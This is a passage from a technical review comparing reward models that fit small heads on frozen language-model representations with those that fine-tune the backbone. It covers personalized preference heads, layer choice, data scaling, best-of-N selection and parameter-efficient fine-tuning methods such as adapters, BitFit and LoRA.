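The matrix A has B rows, each a direction in representation space, and the vector w_u holds person u's B weights. Comparisons from many people determine A. For a new person, A stays fixed and only w_u has to be fitted, by logistic regression on the B numbers Azᵢ. With B = 8 and d = 4,096, A has 32,768 weights and each new person adds eight. By the same rule of thumb, eight weights need about 16 comparisons, or fewer if a penalty or constraint restricts them. LoRe constrains the weights to be non-negative and sum to one.

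In *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features*, Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues (2025) arrived at the same formula but trained all of a Gemma 2B model to produce the shared features, freezing it only when adapting to new people. They simulated people who each liked or disliked 13 measurable properties of a text, such as its length. After 10 comparisons from a new simulated person, the model predicted about 70% of that person's choices. Refitting the last layer of an ordinary reward model on the same 10 comparisons did not improve that model. Barreto and colleagues conclude that features learned without distinguishing people miss what people disagree about. That may be right, but 10 comparisons could hardly have determined the last layer's 2,048 weights, whatever the features captured.

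They also prove that the number of people matters separately from the number of comparisons. With a fixed group of raters, the error bound does not shrink to zero however many comparisons each rater supplies. For a fixed total number of comparisons, the bound is smallest when each rater supplies only one. *Personalized Alignment Revisited* (2026) studies the same structure of shared features and personal linear heads, and argues that diversity among users is necessary and sufficient for it. Diversity is necessary because if all raters had the same weights, their choices would reveal only one direction.

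The results with real people are much weaker than those with simulated ones. Bose and colleagues reported 71% accuracy for new participants in PRISM from about four comparisons each, against 61% for one shared head. Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*, could not reproduce LoRe's accuracies. After writing to LoRe's developers, they reported that a preprocessing bug had affected the published numbers. Their own method splits each person's weights into a shared part and a personal deviation, w_u = w̄ + δ_u, and allows negative weights, so one direction can represent both liking and disliking a quality. On the Community Alignment dataset, where the 200 people they sampled had a median of 225 comparisons each, the method beat the original reward model by 3 percentage points. Setting every δ_u to zero changed its accuracy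 by less than 0.1 points, so nearly all the gain came from the shared part.

*PerSPL* (Xu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) trains a head like LoRe's on unlabelled responses as well as labelled pairs. It first pushes the average score of each labelled pair towards zero, which makes scores for different prompts more comparable. It then uses the head to label single responses as good or bad for a given person, keeps only the confident labels, and retrains the head.

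| Study and method | New people | Comparisons from each | Accuracy beside one shared reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barreto and colleagues | 500 simulated | 10 | higher, at about 70% |
| Bose and colleagues, LoRe | 643 in PRISM | about 4 | 10 points higher, before the bug came to light |
| Xu and colleagues, LoRe rerun | Chatbot Arena users | 12 | 0.3 points higher |
| Xu and colleagues, PerSPL | Chatbot Arena users | 12 | 2.9 points higher |
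| Eldagla and colleagues | 60 in Community Alignment | 5 | 1.2 points lower |
| Eldagla and colleagues | 60 in Community Alignment | 50 | no clear difference |

So 10 to 50 comparisons are enough to place a person among a few shared directions, provided that people differ along them. Eldagla and colleagues confirmed that their method can find personal preferences by injecting an artificial one into PRISM's vectors, which raised accuracy from 54% to 83%. The real differences may be weaker than the artificial one, or the representation may not encode them linearly. PerSPL's 2.9-point gain is not clear evidence of such differences, because the shared head in that comparison had no unlabelled responses to learn from. PerSPL's rerun of LoRe showed a clearer benefit, 2.5 to 4 points for new people on summaries of Reddit posts.

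*One Adapts to Any* (2026) keeps the small set of personal weights but learns initial values for them that a few comparisons can quickly adapt to a new person. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Using Context Is Not Enough*, argue that a few shared reward functions are too restrictive. They fine-tune the whole reward model and adjust weight matrices inside it for each person. On three benchmarks with simulated users, their method beat *One Adapts to Any* by 2 to 6 points. But because the network's internal weights now differ between people, a single stored vector per response can no longer be reused for everyone.

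### A small head on interpretable directions

A representation's individual numbers rarely mean anything by themselves. A sparse autoencoder is a network that learns a large dictionary of directions and rewrites each representation as a sum of a few of them. People can often name what a direction stands for. *SparseRM* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses such a dictionary to pick the inputs of a reward head.

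SparseRM runs preferred and rejected responses through a frozen model and counts how often each entry in a dictionary of hidden-state directions is active for each group. It keeps the 128 entries most skewed towards preferred responses and the 128 most skewed towards rejected ones, then measures how far each response's hidden state points along these 256 directions. A small neural network with 0.13 million parameters turns the 256 numbers into a score. If a linear head replaced this network, SparseRM would be an ordinary linear reward model restricted to 256 of the available directions.

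With about 1,000 labelled samples per task on Gemma 2 9B, SparseRM was right on 94.4% of safety pairs, 90.2% of red-teaming pairs and 93.6% of truthfulness pairs. It did better than most of the LoRA-tuned reward models in the comparison, which trained 39 to 108 million parameters. Most of the accuracy evidently came from the frozen representation, and SparseRM's dictionary contributed little. A head on the full hidden state scored 94.7%, 90.3% and 93.6%, and using random directions instead of the dictionary's lowered accuracy by only 1.4 to 2.9 points.

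The researchers used the reward models to filter training data for the language model, which then scored 79.9% on safety with SparseRM, against 78.7% with the head on the full hidden state and 78.1% with no filter. They attribute SparseRM's advantage to the selected directions changing less between the labelled data and the model's own responses. The gains are only 1.2 and 1.8 points, so this explanation needs more evidence. The clearer benefit is that a person can inspect the 256 directions, provided someone has trained a sparse autoencoder for the right layer. For Gemma 2 9B, the published autoencoders covered three layers.

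### Who gains when compute is plentiful

Sun and colleagues, who propose using stored embeddings, raise the objection that a large laboratory can fine-tune a reward model whenever it needs one, at a small cost compared with training the policy. Computing costs keep falling, end-to-end training has prevailed in most areas of machine learning, and they concede that their case may hold only for a limited time.

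The objection holds for a single general-purpose reward model at a large laboratory. Errors in the reward carry over into the policy, so even a small loss of accuracy can outweigh the savings from skipping fine-tuning. Researchers with few GPUs are in a different position, especially when a result needs hundreds of repeated runs to be convincing. So are companies that can obtain a model's samples and embeddings but not its weights, and anyone who is short of labels, since more computing power does not produce more human judgements.

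Large laboratories would benefit from freezing the backbone when they need many reward functions at once. Separate fine-tuned copies of an 8-billion-parameter model for a million people would take 16 petabytes, while eight weights per person on a shared backbone would add 16 megabytes in total, and one pass through the backbone is enough to score a response for everyone. The value of this saving depends on whether personal weights predict real people's choices better than a shared head does, and so far they have done so only slightly or not at all.

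## How much preference information a frozen model holds

Whether these savings are worthwhile depends on how much accuracy the model loses when the backbone is frozen. In studies that compare the two designs directly, training the backbone as well as the head raises accuracy by 0 to 11 percentage points. The gain depends on which layer feeds the head and on the number and kind of preference comparisons. Unless stated otherwise, accuracy here means the share of response pairs that a model ranks correctly, so random guessing gives 50%.

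### A linear head on a vision-language model

In October 2026 Li and colleagues published the most detailed study of a strictly linear head. Their head averages the response's token vectors and takes a weighted sum of the result, with no added constant. They put it on Qwen3-VL models of 2, 4, 8 and 32 billion parameters. A typical training pair is a caption and a corrupted copy that differs by one colour, number or position word. Li and colleagues estimate that fitting the head takes about a thousandth as much computation as full fine-tuning.

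They compared the head on the largest backbone with GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model, and, on one benchmark, with the backbone itself used as a judge.

| Scorer | Multimodal RewardBench | VL-RewardBench | Multimodal RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear head on the frozen 32B backbone | 73.3% | 72.4% | 59.9% |
| GPT-4o as judge | 72.8% | 65.8% | 59.7% |
| The same 32B backbone as judge | – | – | 64.6% |

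The head's 6.6-point lead over GPT-4o on VL-RewardBench is the only one large enough to rule out chance, and GPT-4o is an old reference point. The comparison with the backbone is more informative. When the backbone is used as a judge, reading both responses and generating a verdict, it scores 4.7 points higher than the head does on the same frozen weights. So the frozen model holds preference information that this head does not extract. The head needs much less compute, because it takes only one forward pass per response and generates no text.

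Fitting a linear head ranks responses much more accurately than scoring each one by the probability the frozen model assigns to it, which needs no further training. On the 4-billion-parameter backbone, the linear head ranks 72.4% of Multimodal RewardBench pairs correctly, compared with 57.1% for the probability method.

These overall figures obscure an odd gap in the benchmark's safety category, where the head on the 2-billion-parameter backbone scored 99.8% and the head on the 8-billion one scored 18.7%. Repeated runs showed that the difference came from response length. The smaller backbone's head gave longer responses lower scores (a correlation of −0.57), while the larger one's gave them higher scores (+0.44), although both learned from the same kind of pairs. Li and colleagues therefore also report accuracy on five core categories, which exclude safety and visual question answering.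 On these, the head on the 8-billion backbone scores higher, at 65.8% against 60.2%.

### Choosing the layer and the pooling

The best layer was four layers below the top in the 2-billion-parameter model, six below in the 4-billion model and twelve below in both larger ones. On the 4-billion model, moving the head from the last layer to the best one raised accuracy on the five core categories from 57.5% to 63.3%. Other changes to the training recipe, including to the loss, the number of steps and the order of the pairs, each moved the benchmark score by at most 1.4 points. GLM-4.1V-9B, a model from another family, also did best with the head twelve layers below the top, scoring 69.2% overall against 62.8% at the last layer.

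A likely reason is that the model has to predict the next token from the last layer's vectors. Information that does not help with that can fade in the last few layers, even if it matters for judging the whole response.

Finding the right layer takes some labelled data. Li and colleagues chose theirs by accuracy on Multimodal RewardBench, so they do not count that benchmark as evidence that the head works on new data. They also found that quick tests can mislead. When they briefly fitted heads on stored vectors from every layer, using only the last token's vector looked better than averaging over all the response's tokens on three of the four backbones. In the one full training run that compared the two methods, using the last token scored 7.5 points lower.

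### When unfreezing helps

Li and colleagues tested what training the backbone adds. They fitted a linear head on the frozen 2-billion-parameter backbone to 15,000 pairs from RLAIF-V, a public dataset of responses ranked by AI feedback, then fine-tuned the language network and head together on the same pairs. They also fitted a frozen head to 15,000 of their own edited captions. Some of VL-RewardBench's pairs occur in RLAIF-V, so the last column excludes those pairs.

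| Training pairs | Backbone | New pairs of the same kind | Multimodal RewardBench, overall | Five core categories | VL-RewardBench, no overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLAIF-V | frozen | 55.1% | 57.7% | 54.4% | 67.2% |
| RLAIF-V | trained | 63.7% | 68.6% | 61.3% | 72.7% |
| Edited captions | frozen | 82.0% | 67.3% | 57.4% | 74.7% |

On the RLAIF-V pairs, unfreezing the model added 11 points overall and 7 on the core categories. The head on the frozen model had barely learned the task, scoring 55.1% on new pairs from its training distribution.

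But the frozen head trained on edited captions used the same layer of the same network, and it recovered 3 of those 7 points. It also did better than the fine-tuned model on VL-RewardBench. So a good part of what fine-tuning seemed to add was already in the frozen representation, where a weighted sum could extract it, but training on the RLAIF-V pairs had not found the right weights. The comparison isn't perfectly fair, because the edited captions are longer and gave the head more than twice as much text. Each figure also comes from a single run.

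With edited captions, unfreezing the model did not help. A fully fine-tuned 2-billion-parameter model scored 58.2% overall, compared with 68.2% for a linear head on a frozen model, but the runs came from different series and much of the difference may come from the erratic safety category. At 8 billion parameters and above, full fine-tuning matched the linear head on Multimodal RewardBench. At 32 billion, it scored lower than the head on VL-RewardBench, in a run that stopped early. Perhaps full fine-tuning lets the network detect artificial edits through shortcuts that a linear head cannot express.

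A larger frozen backbone can partly replace fine-tuning. With the same number of RLAIF-V pairs, a head on the frozen 4-billion-parameter model scored 59.8% on the core categories, compared with 54.4% for the smaller model when frozen and 61.3% when fine-tuned. On the full VL-RewardBench, however, it scored 4 points lower than the head on the frozen smaller model.

### Benchmark accuracy and best-of-N

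Accuracy on benchmark pairs was a poor guide to how useful a head is. Two heads described earlier differed by 6.4 points at judging hallucinations but had almost the same accuracy on the core categories, 59.7% and 60.3%. The head that was worse on hallucinations was 6.6 points better on reasoning.

Li and colleagues then used their heads for best-of-16 selection on 500 hard questions about images. When the 8-billion-parameter model generated the answers, its most likely answer was right 64.8% of the time, and a majority vote among 16 answers was right 66.8%. Selecting with the head on the 2-billion-parameter backbone raised accuracy to 77.6%. The head on the 8-billion-parameter backbone, which is better on the core categories, reached 74.0%. When the 2-billion-parameter model generated the answers, the head on the larger backbone did better, with 76.2% against 74.2%.

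Training the head also mattered less than one might conclude from these gains. Choosing the answer to which the untrained 2-billion-parameter backbone assigned the highest probability worked about as well, scoring 76.0% on the 8-billion-parameter model's answers. On two standard sets of mathematics and college-level questions, where the most common answer is usually right, majority vote beat the 8-billion-parameter backbone's head by 1.4 to 3.8 points.

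Captions are harder because free text has no majority answer to count. Li and colleagues measured the share of captions that mention an object absent from the picture. Without selection, this share was 35% to 40%, depending on the generator and the set of prompts. Always choosing the best of 16 captions would have reduced it to between 6% and 9%, but the heads trained on edited captions did not reduce it. The heads ranked a caption above a copy with a single error at least 93% of the time, but that difference in score was small compared with the ordinary variation among 16 real captions.

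Changing the training pairs helped. A simple program checked the models' own captions and answers, and each new pair contained a correct output and a wrong one for the same prompt. A head trained on 3,462 of these pairs cut the share of captions that mentioned objects absent from the image by 5.1 percentage points, and by 4.1 points on prompts it had not been trained on. Its accuracy on VL-RewardBench was 61.5%, down from 67.9% for the head it replaced. The same program labelled the captions and measured the result, so the finding covers absent objects and not truthfulness in general.

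### Frozen heads stop gaining from more data

The clearest evidence on the number of comparisons comes from an older study on text, *Regularizing Hidden States Enables Learning Generalizable Reward Model for LLMs*. Yang, Ding and colleagues (2024) trained reward models on 8,000, 40,000 and 400,000 comparisons from Unified-Feedback, a large public collection, with the instruction-tuned Gemma 2B as the main backbone. The study compared a small nonlinear head on the frozen backbone, a linear head on a backbone adapted with LoRA, and a third design, described below, that added a text-generation loss to LoRA training. They tested the models on new pairs from Unified-Feedback and on two collections with different prompts and responses, HHH-Alignment and MT-Bench.

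| Comparisons | Test | Frozen | LoRA | LoRA with text loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | Unified-Feedback | 62.2% | 66.1% | 69.0% |
| 8,000 | HHH-Alignment | 68.8% | 65.1% | 71.9% |
| 8,000 | MT-Bench | 67.6% | 67.7% | 69.8% |
| 40,000 | Unified-Feedback | 63.9% | 68.8% | 71.5% |
| 40,000 | HHH-Alignment | 68.6% | 70.3% | 78.7% |
| 40,000 | MT-Bench | 68.2% | 69.1% | 73.0% |
| 400,000 | Unified-Feedback | 63.8% | 72.1% | 73.2% |
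| 400,000 | HHH-Alignment | 66.4% | 73.4% | 79.8% |
| 400,000 | MT-Bench | 69.5% | 71.2% | 73.4% |

On new pairs from the training collection, training on fifty times as much data raised the frozen model's score by 1.6 points and the LoRA model's by 6 points. The frozen model did not improve between 40,000 and 400,000 comparisons. Its remaining errors therefore come from the limits of what a small network can extract from this representation, not from a shortage of labels.

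Even a nonlinear head on the frozen backbone levelled off at about 64% accuracy, while a model with a trainable backbone reached 72% on the same test. This is evidence against linear realisability for this backbone, since under that assumption a linear head with enough well-spread data should come close to the best possible accuracy.

The choice is less clear with little data. On HHH-Alignment, the frozen model scored 3.7 points higher than the fine-tuned one at 8,000 comparisons and 7 points lower at 400,000. Yang, Ding and colleagues attribute the early lead to fine-tuning from a randomly initialised head, which they say damages useful pretrained features (see the next section). But the lead is weak evidence, because it amounts to about eight of the roughly 220 pairs in HHH-Alignment. On MT-Bench, the two models were level at 8,000. A developer with a few thousand comparisons could reasonably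 expect a frozen backbone to score about 4 points lower on familiar prompts and perhaps no lower on unfamiliar ones.

For their own method, Yang, Ding and colleagues keep the language model's output layer and place the reward head beside it, on the same hidden states. Training then minimises

(1 − α) × (Bradley–Terry loss) + α × (text-generation loss),

with α = 0.01 in most runs. The most reliable version of the second loss rewards the network for giving high probability to the preferred responses. This keeps the hidden states useful for generating text while they adapt to the comparisons. With 8,000 comparisons, the method did better on all three tests than the frozen model did with 400,000. It also reduced overoptimisation. When reward models built on Mistral 7B chose among up to 405 responses, a separate reward model that stood in for human judgement scored the choices of the regularised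 model at about 1.5 and those of the ordinary one at about 0.5.

Training the backbone under constraints therefore worked better than freezing it or training it with unrestricted LoRA. Training a 2-billion-parameter reward model with LoRA on 40,000 comparisons took a moderate amount of compute, about 30 hours on one workstation GPU, and the trained model scored 4.9 points higher than the frozen model on Unified-Feedback.

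Accuracy is harder to interpret when a frozen model has no trained counterpart. For a reinforcement learning experiment in *Or Else*, Rane, Tyagi and Manry (2026) needed a reward model that took little compute. They froze a 1-billion-parameter Llama model, stored its weights at 4-bit precision, and trained a nonlinear head on 8,000 comparisons from HH-RLHF. The head ranked 60% to 61% of its training pairs correctly, and its accuracy on new pairs is probably lower. It has about a million weights, enough to memorise 8,000 labels, so its low training accuracy probably reflects the short training, three brief passes over the data, as much as the content of the representation. Kirin's linear head did about as well on the same dataset, and Cho and Sun's head on Gemma 2B, which they fitted under a privacy constraint, reached about 59%.

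### A reward model from an image generator

The gap between frozen and trained backbones also appears in image generators. *DiT-Reward* (Yang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) builds a reward model for images from Stable Diffusion 3.5, a diffusion transformer that generates an image by removing noise step by step. The reward model averages the image tokens' vectors within each of several layers, concatenates the averages and passes the result to a nonlinear head, which has about 10 million parameters in the frozen version. The paper tests the models on four sets of human preferences between images.

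| Backbone | Training | ImageReward | PickScore | HPDv2 | HPDv3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8.1 billion parameters | head only | 57.5% | 60.9% | 78.0% | 72.3% |
| 8.1 billion parameters | backbone and head | 67.0% | 66.7% | 85.6% | 77.6% |
| 2.5 billion parameters | backbone and head | 57.9% | 60.9% | 79.7% | 71.5% |

Training the large backbone added 5.3 to 9.5 points over freezing it. The frozen backbone was about as accurate as a fully trained one less than a third of its size. Freezing may therefore be a worthwhile trade-off for a developer who already runs the larger generator.

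Yang, Ma and colleagues also tested single layers of the frozen network on HPDv3. Accuracy rose from 58.7% at the first of the 38 layers to 72.0% at layer 24, then fell towards the last layer. The best combination of layers from different depths reached 72.7%, still about 5 points below the trained network.

### Linear signals of correctness

Frozen representations are most informative about whether the model's own answer is correct. In *Mining Intrinsic Rewards from LLM Hidden States for Efficient Best-of-N Sampling*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) had Llama 3.1 8B solve 3,000 competition problems from the MATH dataset. At each layer, they averaged the hidden states over the solution, compressed the average to 50 numbers and fitted a linear classifier to predict whether the solution was correct. The classifiers were about 80% accurate on held-out solutions at every layer. Guessing would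 give little more than 50%, because the model solves about half of such problems.

Part of that 80% may come from recognising hard problems, as happened with some of the Q-Probe heads. Best-of-N selection is a stricter test because all the candidates answer the same question.

For that purpose Guo, Yang and colleagues built SWIFT. It stacks the hidden states of all layers for each token and computes two linear functions of the result, a reward rₜ and a gate gₜ, which a logistic function squeezes between 0 and 1. The score of a solution is the weighted average

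R = Σₜ gₜrₜ / Σₜ gₜ.

Every trained part is a linear layer, but the score is not linear in any fixed φ because the gates also depend on the hidden states. For Llama 3.1 8B, the model has about 270,000 parameters. It was trained on 6,000 problems with eight solutions each, and there is a separate version for each dataset and each generator.

On MATH, Llama 3.1 8B solved 47.2% of the test problems with a single attempt. Using SWIFT to choose among 64 attempts raised this to 62.6%, compared with 53.4% for an 8-billion-parameter Skywork reward model and 50.2% for EurusRM-7B, which Guo and colleagues fine-tuned further on the same problems and solutions. Across three generators and several attempt counts, SWIFT beat the fine-tuned EurusRM by an average of 6.4 points on MATH but only 0.6 on GSM8K, a set of easier school problems. Using four layers instead of all 33 sets of hidden states made almost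 no difference.

Here a small model on frozen states beat fine-tuned networks more than 20,000 times its size. It had the advantage of using the states of the model that wrote the answer, which partly reflect how confident that model was, while the other reward models received only the text. The labels also helped, because a program can check an answer against the solution, which avoids the disagreement found in human preferences. The result is weak evidence about whether tone, helpfulness or tact are as easy to read from frozen states.

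### The strongest reward models train the backbone

RewardBench 2 is the usual test for current text reward models. According to *Beyond Rubrics* (2026), it has 1,865 cases, most of which compare one good response with three bad ones. Random guessing gets about 25% on these, and scores look lower than on pairwise tests. For example, a model that ranks 90% of pairs correctly would pick the best of four responses about 73% of the time if its three comparisons were independent.

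*Skill-RM* (2026) compares several systems on RewardBench 2. Skywork-Reward-V2 on Llama 3.1 8B scored highest among them, at 84.1%. A 32-billion-parameter language model that judges by written criteria scored 82.3%, the Skywork model on Qwen3 8B scored 78.2%, and INF-ORM, a 70-billion-parameter reward model, scored 76.5%. Skywork's models give each response a single score, as a head-only model does. The comparison includes no head-only model, so it does not show how far behind one would be.

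Skywork's developers probably trained the backbone too, which is standard practice according to *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (Duan, Rong and colleagues, 2026). Skywork's results would be hard to explain if the backbone were frozen. The Llama 3.1 8B version scores 92.8% on RM-Bench, another benchmark of response pairs, and a version trained on a set of 40 million pairs scores 96.0%, according to figures reproduced in *Patterning in Practice* (2026). A linear head on this backbone would have 4,096 weights and should stop improving long before 40 million pairs, as the frozen Gemma model did by 40,000.

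The starting network affects a reward model's accuracy even when training updates all of its weights. The Skywork model scores 82.6% on RM-Bench when it starts from Qwen3 8B, ten points lower than when it starts from Llama 3.1 8B. Among reward models with a frozen backbone, ArmoRM (2024) has probably come closest to the top of such rankings, but its backbone had already gone through full reward-model training.

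Scoring each response with a single number has limits even when the backbone is trained. *Support Vector Rubrics* (2026) reports that Skywork has the highest average over three benchmarks, 90.3%, but scores only 64.1% on the part of RewardBench 2 that tests precise instruction following, where a language model that judges by learned written criteria scores 81.9%. Details such as whether a response has exactly three paragraphs or avoids a certain word are hard to preserve in one vector, though they are easy to check by going through the response.

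### What explains the gap

A linear head on a frozen model may predict preferences poorly for several reasons. It may read the wrong layer, the preference information may be in φ but not linearly readable, or φ may have lost the information. In the last case, the information is missing only from the single vector that the head reads, because the frozen network still receives the whole text and its early layers still represent every token. Each explanation implies a different remedy, so testing the remedies can distinguish them.

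If a head does poorly because it reads the wrong layer, the same head will do better on another layer. In Li and colleagues' comparisons across layers, a better layer added 3 to 7 points. The head that Yang, Ding and colleagues trained on a frozen model read only the last layer, so the choice of layer may explain some of its 8-point deficit at 400,000 comparisons. In *DiT-Reward* the layer can't be the main problem, because the head already combined several layers, and none of the single layers or pairs tested came within 4 points of the trained network.

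If the information is present but not linear, a larger head on the same vector can extract it. Kirin gained 3.4 points this way. Yang, Ding and colleagues' frozen head was already nonlinear and still fell far behind, so the limits of a linear head do not explain their gap, though a much larger head might have extracted more. When they trained the backbone too, the linear head scored higher than the nonlinear one. On RewardBench, with 400,000 comparisons and the text-generation loss, the linear and nonlinear heads scored 71.5% and 70.8% on Gemma 2B, and 79.5% and 77.6% on Mistral 7B. Fine-tuning apparently arranges the relevant information along a direction that a linear head can use.

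No head on φ can recover information that φ has lost, but the other token vectors or the network's own output might still contain it. The small transformers in *IntelliAsk* came within 1 point of full training, although this result was on rubric labels. The 32-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL backbone scored 4.7 points higher as a judge than with a linear head. The judge also compares the two responses directly and uses more computation, so information missing from φ may not explain its whole advantage.

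Li and colleagues' results add a fourth explanation for a low score, which is that the training comparisons lead the fit to the wrong direction. Their experiments can test this directly because changing the training pairs changes only θ. On the same frozen 2-billion-parameter backbone, replacing RLAIF-V pairs with edited captions raised the VL-RewardBench score by 7.5 points, and training on pairs from the models' own checked outputs reduced hallucinated objects, which edited captions had not done. In both cases the representation already held the information the head needed, so a low score from one head on a frozen backbone is weak evidence that the information is missing.

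These results come from different backbones, tasks and kinds of label. *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that earlier work predicted rewards from hidden states without identifying how those states organise the information. *Probing Preference Representations* (2025) tests a reward model's representation on six dimensions of preference, with a simple classification task for each. Running the same tests on a backbone before and after fine-tuning would show which dimensions become easier to read from its representation.

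Measuring how much each explanation contributes would require fitting a series of models on the same text backbone and the same large set of human comparisons. The series would start with a linear head at every layer, followed by a larger head on the best layer's vector, a small transformer on all the response's tokens and, finally, the whole network. The gain at each step would measure, in order, how much is lost by using the wrong layer, restricting the head to a linear function, compressing the response into one vector and leaving the backbone untrained. All but the last step can use stored representations.

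## Parameter-efficient fine-tuning and how it differs from a frozen backbone

Parameter-efficient fine-tuning (PEFT) falls between using a frozen backbone and full fine-tuning, because it trains only a small set of added or selected parameters. Most PEFT methods, including LoRA, change the computation inside the network, so training changes the representation φ even when the pretrained weights stay frozen. A head-only reward model keeps φ fixed because all its trained parameters come after φ.

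### What each method trains

In *Parameter-Efficient Transfer Learning for NLP*, Houlsby, Giurgiu and colleagues (2019) inserted small networks called adapters into each transformer layer, one after the attention step and one after the feed-forward step. An adapter shrinks a vector of d numbers to m numbers, applies a nonlinear function, expands the result back to d numbers and adds it to the original vector. Its weights start near zero, so at first it passes vectors through almost unchanged. One adapter has 2md + d + m parameters, which is 34,824 for d = 2,048 and m = 8. On GLUE, a collection of language-understanding tasks, Google's BERT-Large model scored 80.0 with adapters and 80.4 with full fine-tuning. The adapter version trained 3.6% as many parameters per task as full fine-tuning.

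Most layers in BERT multiply a vector by a matrix and then add a bias vector. In *BitFit*, Ben-Zaken, Ravfogel and Goldberg (2021) trained only these bias vectors and the final classifier, less than 0.1% of the network's parameters. Changing a bias shifts that layer's output by the same amount for every input, but later layers process the shifted vectors nonlinearly, so the representation φ changes by different amounts for different texts. BERT-Base scored 82.4 on GLUE this way and 82.3 with full fine-tuning.

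*LoRA* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) keeps each chosen weight matrix W₀ fixed and adds a product of two thin matrices, BA, so that the layer computes W₀h + BAh. B starts at zero and A at random values, which leaves the network's output unchanged when training begins. After training, BA can be added to W₀ to give a single matrix, so a LoRA-tuned model runs as fast as the original, whereas adapters add steps to every pass. On GLUE, RoBERTa-Base, a successor to BERT-Base, averaged 87.2 with LoRA, 86.4 with full fine-tuning and 85.2 with bias-only tuning.

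In *Head2Toe*, Evci, Dumoulin and colleagues (2022) kept the whole network frozen and gave the linear head more input features. They collected activations from every layer of an image classifier, averaged neighbouring ones to reduce their number, and scaled each layer's activations to the same overall size. This can still leave more than a million features, so they first trained a head with a penalty that pushes the weights of unhelpful features towards zero. They then kept the features with the largest weights and trained a new linear head on only those.

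| Method | What training changes | Example of the number trained | Does φ change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear head | θ | 2,048 for d = 2,048 | no |
| Head2Toe | a linear head on activations from all layers | often a few thousand features, each with its own weights | no, but φ covers more layers |
| Bias-only tuning | bias vectors and the head | 0.09% of BERT-Base | yes |
| Adapters | inserted networks, normalisation parameters and the head | 34,824 for one adapter with m = 8 | yes |
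| LoRA | B and A in chosen matrices, and the head | 32,768 for one 2,048 × 2,048 matrix at rank 8 | yes |

*Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* (2023) gives the number of weights LoRA trains for one matrix as rank × (inputs + outputs). At rank 8, a 2,048 × 2,048 matrix needs 32,768 trained numbers, which is under 1% of the matrix's 4.2 million weights but 16 times the 2,048 in a linear head. Developers also adapt many matrices at once. Adapting two of this size in each of 18 layers, the depth of Gemma 2B, would add about 1.2 million trained numbers, 576 times as many as the head.

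The number of trained parameters is a poor guide to whether φ changes. Rank-1 LoRA on a single matrix changes φ by training only 4,096 parameters, while the small neural network that Sun, Shen and colleagues fitted to stored vectors has almost 600,000 and leaves φ unchanged. The position of the trained parameters determines both whether φ changes and whether developers can reuse stored representations.

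### What the usual citations support

Cho and Sun cite all four of these works, across two passages, to support their claim that the head-only design is widely used. Only *Head2Toe* keeps the features fixed. In the other three, training changes the network that produces them.

Houlsby and colleagues define adapters by contrast with the head-only design, which they call feature-based transfer. That design computes φ with fixed weights and trains only a new function of φ. They say that an older method that used inner layers as features "only reads from the inner layers", while "adapters write to the inner layers".

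They also tested how far one can get by training only the top of the network. On MNLI, a task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, they compared three ways of training BERT-Base:

| What they trained | Trained parameters | Accuracy on MNLI |
|---|---|---|
| Top layer only | about 9 million | 77.8% |
| Adapters with m = 64 | about 2 million | 83.7% |
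| Whole network | all | 84.4% |

Adapters did 5.9 points better than training only the top layer, with less than a quarter as many trained parameters. The top layer is a whole transformer layer, so training it also changes φ. A linear head would have had about 2,300 weights and would probably have done worse. On 17 other text-classification tasks, however, training only the top few layers, with the number chosen separately for each task, averaged 74.0%, slightly better than full fine-tuning (73.7%) and adapters (73.3%).

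Ben-Zaken and colleagues also tested a frozen backbone. It averaged 62.1 on GLUE, about 20 points below both bias-only and full tuning. On MNLI, which has three possible answers, it scored 42%, compared with about 33% for random guessing. Training a random 0.09% of the network's parameters, the same number as there are biases, raised the GLUE average to 78.5. Training even a small part of the network therefore worked much better than training only a head on fixed features. BERT-Base is a small, old model, and the gap for the reward models in the previous section was at most 11 points, but this result is still an odd one to cite in support of the head-only design.

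*Head2Toe* is better support, with qualifications. Evci and colleagues used 19 image-classification tasks with 1,000 training examples each, and two pretrained networks.

| Method | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|
| Linear head on the last layer | 57.0% | 52.8% |
| Head2Toe | 65.8% | 63.3% |
| Full fine-tuning | 63.6% | 63.2% |

A linear head on fixed features can therefore match fine-tuning when labels are scarce and the head uses features from every layer. With only the last layer, which is what Cho and Sun's φ uses, it fell 7 to 10 points short. When Evci and colleagues also fine-tuned the backbone on the tasks where doing so improved validation results, the averages rose to about 68% for both networks, so freezing still reduced performance. The theorems about linear rewards also assume that φ is given in advance, but Head2Toe uses the labels to choose its features, so its φ depends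 on the training data.

All four works give evidence that adapting a large network requires training few parameters. Ben-Zaken and colleagues also found a smaller gap between training and test accuracy with bias-only tuning than with full tuning, which fits Cho and Sun's remark that light training limits overfitting. They and Evci and colleagues both suggest that fine-tuning mostly exposes knowledge the network already has. Even if so, a weighted sum of the last layer's outputs may not recover it. None of the four works trains a reward model, so they cannot show how developers usually build one, and they give no reason to think that people's rewards are linear in φ. The citations bear only on how widely the design is used and how natural its assumption is. Cho and Sun's theorems do not depend on them, and their own experiment does freeze the backbone.

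### How fine-tuning distorts features

Keeping φ fixed can also be an advantage, because fine-tuning can damage good pretrained features. Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022) showed this in *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* and traced the damage to the head's random starting weights.

In a reward model, the gradient of the comparison loss with respect to the winner's representation is −(1 − p)θ, where p is the probability the model assigns to the correct label. The loser's gradient has the opposite sign. Gradient descent therefore tends to move winners' representations along θ and losers' in the opposite direction. If θ is still random, the backbone learns to move its representations along an arbitrary direction.

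To see where the features move, Kumar and colleagues studied a simple network in which the features are a matrix M times an input vector u, and the score is θ·Mu. For a squared error on a training input u with target t, one small step of gradient descent changes the features of any other input u′ by a multiple of

(t − θ·Mu)(u·u′) θ.

Fine-tuning changes the features of an input u′ only to the extent that u′ resembles the training inputs. If u′ is perpendicular to all of them, its features do not change. The head adjusts to the changed features, so it gives wrong scores to inputs whose features have not changed.

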